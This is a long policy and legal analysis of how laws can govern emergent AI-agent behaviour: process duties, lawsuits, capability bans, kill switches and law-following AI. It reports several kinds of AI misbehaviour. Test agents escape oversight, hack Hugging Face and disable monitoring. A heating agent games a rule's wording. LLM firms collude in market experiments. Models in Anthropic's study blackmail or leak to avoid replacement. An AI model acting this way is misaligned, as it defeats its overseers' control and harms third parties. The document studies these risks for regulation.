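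An anti-avoidance rule would matter if the agent were cleverer. Suppose the law required a flat to measure 18°C at noon each day, and the agent complied with the wording by heating it only from eleven until noon. Under a rule modelled on Part IVA, the outcome would depend on the purpose shown by the heating pattern, and the only plausible purpose is to pass the reading. But Part IVA applies to a person's purpose, so the legislature would have to add that a company is responsible for the purposes its software appears to pursue.

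The company could have known that leaving a tenant without heat was wrong without foreseeing that its agent would do it. Principles help answer the legal question but don't help predict what the agent will do. They may still encourage precautions, because a manager who must consider good outcomes for tenants has a reason to ask how the agent might harm them.

Principles are less helpful in milder cases. If the agent had let the flat cool to 17°C at night, inspectors might well disagree about whether that was a good outcome, and the company might learn the answer only from a court. *The Problem of Complex Legislation* argues that people should be able to know the law reasonably well in advance, and that a chance to contest a decision afterwards is a poor substitute. Braithwaite's combination would suit this case better than a rule or a principle alone. The legislature could make good outcomes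 for tenants the binding principle and give 18°C, day and night, as an example of what it requires. The manager could then have given that number to the agent along with the target.

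## Duties on developers, and bans on building certain systems

People at the property company had already made the choices that mattered before the heating agent closed a valve. AI developers make similar choices when they decide to train, test or release a model, or to keep it running. These are deliberate acts by people whom a court can identify, so a law that regulates those acts largely avoids the difficulty of premise 2. Its drafters have to describe what a careful developer would do rather than what the system will do, though this is not always easier.

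### When to regulate planning

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, then both at Harvard, asked when a government should require firms to plan for risks instead of telling them what equipment to use or what result to achieve. Their answer depends on whether the government can measure results and on how similar the firms are:

| | Firms are much alike | Firms differ widely |
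|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Prescribe the result or the technology | Prescribe the result |
| Results are hard to measure | Prescribe the technology | Require planning |

AI developers mostly belong in the bottom right cell. The worst results are rare or have never happened, so a regulator has little to count. Developers' training methods differ and may change within months. Developers also know far more about their own models than any agency does.

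Coglianese and Lazer warn that planning duties give regulators the difficult job of telling a serious plan from one that only looks serious. The duties also work better when firms have their own reasons to carry out the plan. A food company has such a reason because it will lose customers if it poisons them. An AI developer has a weaker reason to be careful if it is racing to release a model and most of the harm would fall on third parties, as it did on Hugging Face.

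### Toxic chemicals and contaminated food

By the end of the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and to write plans for using less, but most of these states did not require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear tested the effect in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), using data on about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws. Factories that had to write plans reported releasing roughly 30% less than they otherwise would have. Bennear could detect the effect only for about the first six years after a state adopted its law. Perhaps managers made the cheap improvements first, and nothing forced them to make the expensive ones.

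The factories reported these figures themselves, and only if they used more than a threshold amount of a chemical. In a paper the following year, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts might have come from plants that dropped below the threshold and stopped reporting. Even after allowing for this, the law had a real effect, though it mostly required paperwork.

Food safety plans are a stricter version of the same idea. Since the late 1990s, a federal rule has required American meat and poultry plants to list the hazards in their process, find the steps where they can control each hazard, set a limit for each step (such as a minimum cooking temperature), and keep records. The rule also set a maximum share of samples that could test positive for salmonella. The share of broiler chickens testing positive fell from 20% before the rule to about 9% in 2000. In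 2001, a federal appeals court ruled in *Supreme Beef v. USDA* that the government could not close a plant just for failing the salmonella test, and by 2005 the share had climbed back to about 16%. The timing suggests that the plans worked better when the government could close plants for failing the test, but this is weak evidence because the government did not choose its samples to measure national trends.

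Makers of fruit juice have had to write similar plans since the early 2000s. They too must achieve a measurable result, a 100,000-fold reduction in the most dangerous microbe in their juice. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) estimated that this rule prevents several hundred illnesses a year.

Salmonella, however, is a known hazard, and a plan based on a list of hazards may omit one that nobody has seen. A developer would probably not have listed "agents improvise a message board" before 2026. But some precautions don't need such a list. An alarm on all unexpected traffic leaving a test environment would detect both an agent looking for the scorer and one stealing the answers.

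### Safety plans for advanced models

The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk and California's SB 53 both require planning of this kind:

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with over 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties also require annual revenue over $500 million |
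| Main duties | Test models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect models from theft | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| Who judges the precautions | The European Commission | Mainly the developer, which must keep to its own framework |
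| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Neither set of duties depends on a list of forbidden behaviour. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers must plan for four broad dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and look for others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

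SB 53 requires developers to explain in a framework how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. The planning duty therefore covers internal testing, even though the state decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The AI Act's coverage is less certain because the Commission expects developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

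### Whether compliance becomes box-ticking

Critics of process duties usually object that companies produce documents without improving safety. Kimberly Krawiec, an American law professor, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that there was little evidence that internal compliance programmes deter misconduct, and that they may be largely window-dressing that reduces a company's liability.

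In 2006, for example, a British military patrol plane, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a "safety case", a documented argument that the plane was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people who prepared it had assumed the plane was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

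AI developers have even more freedom over their paperwork. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act leaves a great deal to companies' discretion and lets industry help write the standards, which could weaken the constraints on AI agents. They also find that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office may delay intervention, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise they need. SB 53 also gives careful companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that publishes a vague framework has less to breach than one that makes precise promises.

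There are good replies to the objection. The factories Bennear studied reduced their releases even though most of them were not legally required to carry out their plans. Plans also create evidence, because once a company has written down who must respond to an alarm and how quickly, its staff cannot easily claim later that nobody knew what to do. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, so a sham framework carries some legal risk. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, rather than rely on documents, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

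The Nimrod case is mainly an argument for having someone competent check the plan. Process duties seem worth having when someone does, particularly if the regulator also tests the precautions, for example by asking an outside team to try to break out of the test environment.

### California v. OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and the first page of its complaint cites two older, more general laws instead of SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The other lets public officials end a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something that a whole community or a considerable number of people are entitled to enjoy. Both laws set standards that a court applies after the conduct has occurred.

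The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI did wrong well before the break-in, by choosing to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. The court can therefore judge human conduct without deciding whether an agent "accessed" a server or intended anything. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested models under strict control. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. That claim could succeed even if nobody could have predicted the attack, because it concerns whether OpenAI's conduct matched what it told the public.

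The nuisance claim depends much more on foreseeability. Testing a hacking model is lawful and often useful, so the state has to show that OpenAI tested it unreasonably, and its precautions were unreasonable only if someone could have expected the danger. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also says that the models "do not behave predictably". These claims are compatible, just as the owner of a bad-tempered dog can predict that it may bite without knowing whom. The dog's unpredictability is a reason to build a stronger fence, and on this theory the emergent character of the models' behaviour likewise strengthens the case against the developer.

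The state supports the theory by citing earlier and later failures. It says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each episode was. Failures discovered after July are not evidence of what OpenAI should have expected in July, but they are relevant to whether a court should impose conditions on future tests. Two later OpenAI publications, mentioned in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), are also relevant to that question. One reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and the other found that models become harder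 to supervise as they become more capable.

Public nuisance law has an uneven record against companies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and they eventually settled for $305 million. That precedent helps the state because liability there also rested on a decision made with knowledge of the danger. But the lead paint was already in many houses, while the Hugging Face intrusion mainly harmed one company, so California has to argue that the continuing risk to anyone with an internet connection is itself the nuisance. Courts elsewhere have been wary of extending public nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful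 product.

OpenAI has said publicly that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Even if true, the point about other labs is a poor legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The new safeguards are a better defence, at least against the request for court orders, because a judge has less reason to order what a company already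 does.

The latest step in the case is the complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court. A defendant in California has 30 days after being served to respond, so OpenAI's deadline falls in mid-December at the earliest. OpenAI can answer the allegations or argue that they would not amount to a violation even if they were all true. The second response would lead to the first real test of the nuisance theory.

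PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes an earlier lawsuit that also alleges public nuisance but adds claims for negligence and strict liability. Florida filed the suit in June, before the intrusion, and it concerns ChatGPT as a product.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration generally prefers this kind of after-the-fact liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

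*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) offers a respectable economic argument for this position. It argues that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than the government does, because they can then choose the cheapest precautions. AI developers clearly do know more. But the paper also argues that regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. Both conditions could hold for a large accident involving AI agents, particularly if the victims can't tell whose agents harmed them.

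Lawsuits also need a law that the defendant has broken. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that an agent might do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is probably too pessimistic about civil cases, as California's complaint suggests, but he fairly describes the problem with hacking law. Congress could fill the gap by changing liability law, without writing detailed safety rules. Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill would create a duty of reasonable care, and Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft that would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care.

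Lawsuits and rules also overlap. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order would work much like a set of safety rules, but a judge would write it and it would apply to only one company. A government that relies on lawsuits still needs someone to tell it what happened, and the White House has moved towards a process duty of its own. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" and told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

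### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

Some legislators consider planning and lawsuits too weak for systems that could cause irreversible harm, and want to forbid building them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban any system that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before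 development and get approval before release.

The threshold for the pause is the easiest part to apply, since a developer can estimate the figure before training starts:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens of training text

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 100 billion parameters stays just under the threshold if it trains on 16 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and goes just over with 17 trillion. But operations are only a rough guide to ability. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need an eighth as many in two years, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover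 it.

The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six such traits. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to hack into computers by getting round restrictions, to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction and to modify its own functions.

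Reason objects that this would outlaw the models that leading developers already have. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. Reason also notes that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

Sanders and Casar might reply that they intend the ban to cover current models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites the Hugging Face agents as evidence that companies have already lost control. It also cites promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or delay development if a model became too capable for their safeguards. On that view, a broad ban only makes the companies do what they promised. But Casar also told reporters that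 the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A general-purpose model good enough to help find a new drug can probably also help with AI research, so it is hard to ban the second ability without losing the first.

Self-improvement is the best test of whether drafters can describe a dangerous trait without covering ordinary software. Of the four wordings below, the first two paraphrase the bill and the other two are invented:

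| What the law forbids | Ordinary systems it might cover | Self-improvement it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| A system that can modify its own functions | A spam filter that learns from its users' corrections | A model that designs a separate successor |
| A system that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | A coding assistant, or a program that tunes training settings | Very little |
| A system that doubles its developer's rate of progress | Few, if someone can measure the rate | A speed-up that staff notice only afterwards |
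| Training a very large model that an AI system designed, unless a named employee has reviewed and approved the design | Few | A process in which the employee approves everything |

The rate of progress can be measured, but only imprecisely. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed since an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. If a law used the word "doubles", its application would therefore depend on whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

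The last wording works best because it bans something people do instead of something a system can do. It is an ordinary stated-conduct ban, and it works because a person must still decide to start an expensive training run. But it covers much less than Sanders and Casar want, since a company could keep a model capable of designing its successor. If that capability is itself the danger, because the model might use it without permission, drafters cannot avoid a broad definition.

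Emergence creates another difficulty for capability bans, because developers don't choose all of a model's abilities and may discover some only by testing the finished model. American gun law has dealt with a simpler version of this problem. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the owner of an unregistered machine gun knew of the features that made it one. Otherwise, they could imprison someone who didn't know that his rifle could fire automatically. The Sanders-Casar bill requires only recklessness, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. A developer that tests its model and finds a forbidden trait would from then on knowingly possess a banned system, while one that avoids testing might be able to dispute that it was reckless. A grace period for companies that promptly report such a discovery would remove this incentive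 to avoid testing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a step towards this, because it would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

Even people who worry about advanced AI disagree about the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

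Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports a new agency and might support a temporary pause. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban as too broad and likely to leave the United States behind. He also calls the proposal's approach to benchmarking naive. This criticism is fair, because "human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and a model may pass one test of a skill and fail another. The wording has already changed from the sponsors' early summary, which covered systems that "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of tasks. Current models arguably meet that standard. Stan describes the introduced bill as covering systems that outperform humans at most tasks.

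Casar now calls a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, and thinks it might attract Republicans. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna also plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. A temporary ban makes a clumsy definition easier to defend, because it only delays the companies it covers by mistake rather than permanently denying them the technology.

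### A required off switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let companies build powerful AI systems but require that companies be able to stop them. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, it would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would need the technical ability to halt a model, cut off users, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut down the whole system. They would also have to report certain incidents and preserve records, including the model itself.

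The Department of Homeland Security could then order a company to slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a model, depending on the threat. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* says the triggers include loss of control and "unintended conduct" that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. "Unintended conduct" is close to a legal term for emergent behaviour, and the drafters have not tried to specify the conduct. The department would not have to identify a culprit or find intent before ordering a shutdown.

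It is less clear that the bill would have helped Hugging Face. If loss of control alone is enough to trigger an order, the intrusion would have qualified. But Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the orders as a response to a "deployed model" that causes catastrophic harm, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models in a test. OpenAI could also have stopped its agents at any time if it had known what they were doing. A kill switch is useful only if someone is watching the model, so the bill depends on the monitoring that process duties are supposed to produce. The bill would also do little about open-weight models running on other people's computers.

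Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its models ($500 million ÷ 365), so that would be severe. A company with $50 billion of annual revenue earns about $137 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay for a few days and argue in court than to comply.

Supporters compare the switch to brakes. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said in a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. Those incentives may not be enough without a law, because a company may hesitate to switch off a profitable product when the evidence is ambiguous. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects that kill-switch proposals leave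 it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. The graduated orders address only part of this objection, because a sudden shutdown could itself do harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the model.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in January.

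### Permission that depends on proof

In *When Code Isn't Law* (2024), Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell propose combining several of these tools. They argue that regulators cannot directly analyse, specify or audit deep-learning systems against legal requirements, because the systems' behaviour emerges from training instead of deliberate design. They would still rely on an expert agency, a model that has worked for aviation and nuclear power. The agency would license developers, require disclosures about training data and models, and be able to intervene quickly. In the meantime, governments would support research into AI systems that engineers can prove safe.

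Their claim about auditing is too strong if it means that outsiders can check nothing. Hartline's regret audit, for example, assesses a pricing program by its prices without looking inside it. But testing only samples a system's behaviour, and the Hugging Face agents behaved as they did in circumstances that OpenAI had not meant to create. Licensing deals with this uncertainty by moving the burden of proof to the company. Under an ordinary ban, a company may build a system unless the government can show that the system is forbidden. Marcus prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and head of the Future of Life Institute. It would let companies build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to an independent authority that they can control them. A company that understood its systems too poorly to show this could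 not build them, so it would have a reason to pay for research that might help it understand them.

The standard may delay useful systems for years, or block them permanently if nobody can meet it. A licensing agency could also protect established companies from competitors that cannot afford the process.

Formal verification, which Judge and colleagues also recommend, would give the highest assurance. It means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the proof covers. An engineer could try to prove that a test environment never lets data reach an outside address, and such a proof would hold whatever the agents inside it tried. Proving that a system never manipulates anyone is much harder, because someone would first have to define manipulation precisely enough for a machine to check. This brings the drafters back to premise 1, except that a software specification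 must be far more precise than any statute.

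## Whether AI systems obey prohibitions addressed to them

A language model can accept a requirement in ordinary English, whereas a requirement for a mathematical proof must be precise enough for a machine to check. A company can paste a statute into its agent's instructions, or train the agent to obey the law in general. The prohibition is then addressed to the AI system itself as well as to the people a court can punish.

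### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest proposal of this kind. It proposes that developers design agents to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The second refusal matters more for emergent behaviour, since nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law whenever doing so benefits those users. A henchman would still avoid many crimes, but only because getting caught would hurt its user.

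Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and look up cases themselves. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes rapid growth in this ability, from GPT-3.5 earning at best a B on law school exams in 2022 to OpenAI's o3 earning several A+ grades in 2025.

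The proposal acknowledges that it leaves a good deal open. It would start with the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and it suggests that requiring obedience to every law may be too burdensome. It argues that the case is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials, because immunity rules often protect the state from lawsuits and the threat of prison can't deter software. An agency would therefore have to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

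Someone also has to decide what the law means. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it immediately. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, but the prediction would have to exclude wins gained by hiding evidence or bribing a judge, which would not make the agent's conduct lawful. Many rules that bind governments also never come before a court. And if every agent follows the courts, a single judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

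When the law is unclear, the agent could ask a human lawyer, but asking every time would remove much of the point of having an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues would probably let agents take some legal risk, but they don't say how much risk. Agents act so often that even a low threshold could allow many illegal actions. Under a rule that lets an agent act whenever the chance of illegality is below 5%, 10,000 actions at 4% each would include about 400 illegal ones.

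### Objections to the proposal

Lawfare points out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators write many rules broadly and expect officials to enforce them selectively, so AI agents that obeyed every word would make the law stricter than intended. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and add that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Requiring agents to obey only foundational laws deals with most of the problem, but it leaves out much of the ordinary regulation that emergent behaviour is likely to break, such as a housing rule about heating.

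A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier blog version of the proposal, argued that designing AI systems to follow the law is unnecessary, because a system that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is a good idea in all circumstances. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it. The objection also assumes that developers can already build systems that reliably follow human preferences, which they can't. And people disagree about values, whereas a statute has an agreed text and courts to settle disputes about it.

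That advantage depends on how the agent reads the text. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law will look for the nearest strategy that the wording permits, while an agent trained on its spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid. The first claim is right, and the heating agent that closed a tenant's valves without "disconnecting" anything is an example. The second goes too far, because working out the aim of one statute is a much narrower task than working out what is good. The judges in *Smith v Hughes* needed to know why Parliament had banned soliciting in the street, but they did not have to agree on broader questions of value.

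Some participants at the workshop worried that imposing duties on software would distract attention from the companies that make it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers would have their own duty to ensure that their agents follow the law, so the two duties would reinforce each other. This works in theory, but a company in court would surely prefer to focus on its agent's breach rather than its own.

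Others doubted that an agent can have duties without any rights, since a fair hearing normally includes a lawyer and an appeal. Hernandez Delgado thinks existing law offers examples to follow. Spanish investment funds are not legal persons, but the state can fine them, and claimants can sue them and collect from their assets. An AI agent could similarly have a reserve of money or computing time from which a court could take damages. This would help victims get paid, but it would influence the agent only if the agent acts to protect the reserve.

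Giving agents duties doesn't remove the mental element either, because a court would have to decide what the agent itself intended or knew. When the workshop polled participants on how to do this for humans, they split evenly between looking for an actual mental state and choosing the one that best explains the behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred some form of the second approach, which is similar to Ward and colleagues' test for a trading program's intention.

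A law-following agent might also break the law by discriminating when it refuses requests. Lawfare gives the example of a model that learns in training that men commit more violent crime than women, and then refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. The safeguard against emergent behaviour would then have caused emergent behaviour, since nobody would have specified this discrimination.

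Most of these are design problems. Hernandez Delgado's more basic worry is "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law when someone is checking and breaks it later. An easier test to pass first is whether models obey a written ban when it is shown to them.

### A written ban in a market for two products

*Institutional AI* put language models in charge of two firms that each make two products. Every round, each model chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The models could not talk to each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and to settle on an allocation once they were confident it was the most profitable.

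The experiment copied its market from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. One firm makes product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only the product it makes cheaply. With the earlier study's demand figures, the possibilities work out as follows:

| Outcome | Share of each firm's output in its cheaper product | Price | Profit per firm per round |
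|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 64% | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Complete division of the market | 100% | $70.00 | $1,800 |
| 80 units of one product and 5 of the other | 94% | $57.50 | $1,438 |

The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms specialised beyond the competitive level and how far one firm dominated each product. The top level, severe collusion, begins when a firm puts roughly 84% of its output into one product.

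The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the models ran without intervention. In the second, each model received a notice prohibiting collusion, "market division" and "output restriction", with a short definition of each and a warning that someone might monitor its decisions. In the third, a program monitored the market and imposed penalties.

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average level, all models | Average level, GPT-5 Mini against itself |
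|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 50.0% | 3.10 | 2.93 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 | 3.60 |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 5.6% | 1.82 | 2.07 |

The ban reduced severe collusion from 45 runs to 40, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large almost half the time. Its effect also varied between models. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban, with its average falling from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini colluded more. Each model had only 15 runs per condition, so the increase for GPT-5 Mini may be chance too.

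The monitoring program began with warnings and moved on to fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a firm's profit. A persistent offender could be out of the market for several rounds. The researchers state the condition for deterrence like this:

probability of a sanction × size of the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the market above, dividing the products earns each firm an extra $356 a round. The lowest fine would be 35% of $1,800, or $630, so dividing the market stops being profitable once the chance of that fine in each round reaches about 56.5% (356 ÷ 630). At the highest rate, a 20% chance is enough.

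The sanctions, however, mostly worked by correcting firms after they had begun to divide the market. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had none of these.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the sanctions. Every round, the program sent each firm a notice of its standing with advice to "diversify across commodities", which is a clearer instruction than anything in the written ban. The researchers had also tested several versions of the penalties and kept one that reduced severe collusion, though they collected their final results afterwards. A fairer comparison would have included a group that received the same notices and advice without the fines.

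### An instruction not to collude on price

Keppo and colleagues tried a written instruction as an addition to their experiments with different kinds of sellers. Each seller had one product, which cost $1 to make, and the competitive price was about $1.47. The researchers told GPT-5 Mini to avoid tacit collusion but did not explain how. They ran each combination five times:

| Sellers | Average price without the instruction | Average price with it |
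|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | $2.31 | $1.04 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $2.00 | $1.05 |
| One with good data on its rival, one with poor data | $2.09 | $1.44 |
| Two short-sighted models | $1.05 | $1.03 |

For two patient sellers, one added instruction cut the price from $2.31 to $1.04, well below the competitive level. Under the demand formula Keppo's team used, each seller earns about $22 per 100 potential customers at the competitive price but only about $2 at $1.04. A lawful business would not want an agent that gives up nine-tenths of its profit to avoid breaking a ban. The price without the instruction was also odd, because it was higher than even the $1.92 that a full cartel would charge. At $2.31, each seller earned about $24 per 100 potential customers, barely more than under competition, while customers paid 57% more.

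In the last row of the table, short-sighted sellers charged almost exactly the cost of the product without any ban. This suggests that GPT-5 Mini may have only two behaviours in this market, cooperating and undercutting. If so, the instruction switched it from cooperating to undercutting without making it compete normally.

### Why one ban worked and the other did not

GPT-5 Mini obeyed the instruction in Keppo's market, but in the two-product market it colluded at least as much under the ban as before it, so a difference between models cannot be the main explanation for the different results.

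A better explanation is that it is easier to work out how to comply in one market than in the other. A seller can avoid suspicion of price fixing by lowering its price, and the lower it goes, the safer it is. A firm with two products has no such obvious move. Even under full competition it would put 64% of its output into the product it makes more cheaply, so some specialisation is normal. The ban forbade "specialising on specific products while ceding others" but set no limit, and the same notice told the firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit. A human manager might also have struggled to tell how much specialisation was allowed.

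The two teams also measured different things. Keppo's team measured prices, which matter to customers, but the collusion scale in *Institutional AI* doesn't include them. According to that paper, Lin and colleagues' models often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. As the first table shows, both products would then sell for $57.50, which is below the competitive price, but the scale would still record severe collusion. A model that obeyed the ban on restricting output by making much more of its cheaper product would therefore look like one that had ignored the ban. This probably doesn't explain most of the result, because total profits fell by only 4% under the ban, which suggests that the models changed their behaviour very little.

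The wording could also matter, as it did when Fish and colleagues varied a single sentence about profit. Testing each team's ban in the other team's market would separate the effect of the wording from that of the market. Until someone does this, the two results support at most the conclusion that a model is more likely to obey a ban when it can easily tell what counts as obeying, which lawyers have long said about people.

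### Prohibitions that conflict with a goal

Models sometimes break bans on plainly harmful acts as well as on subtler wrongs such as collusion. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models acting as company agents could blackmail an executive or leak documents to protect their goals or avoid being replaced. When the researchers added direct instructions against such acts, including an order not to jeopardise human safety, harmful acts became less frequent but remained far from rare. Some models mentioned the prohibition in their reasoning and then broke it. These were close to ideal conditions for a written ban, because the scenario was simple and the instructions were short and relevant.

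Newer models do much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published a few months later, reported hardly any such behaviour in similar scenarios. The improvement came from training rather than a line in the instructions, though some of it may be because the models suspected they were being tested.

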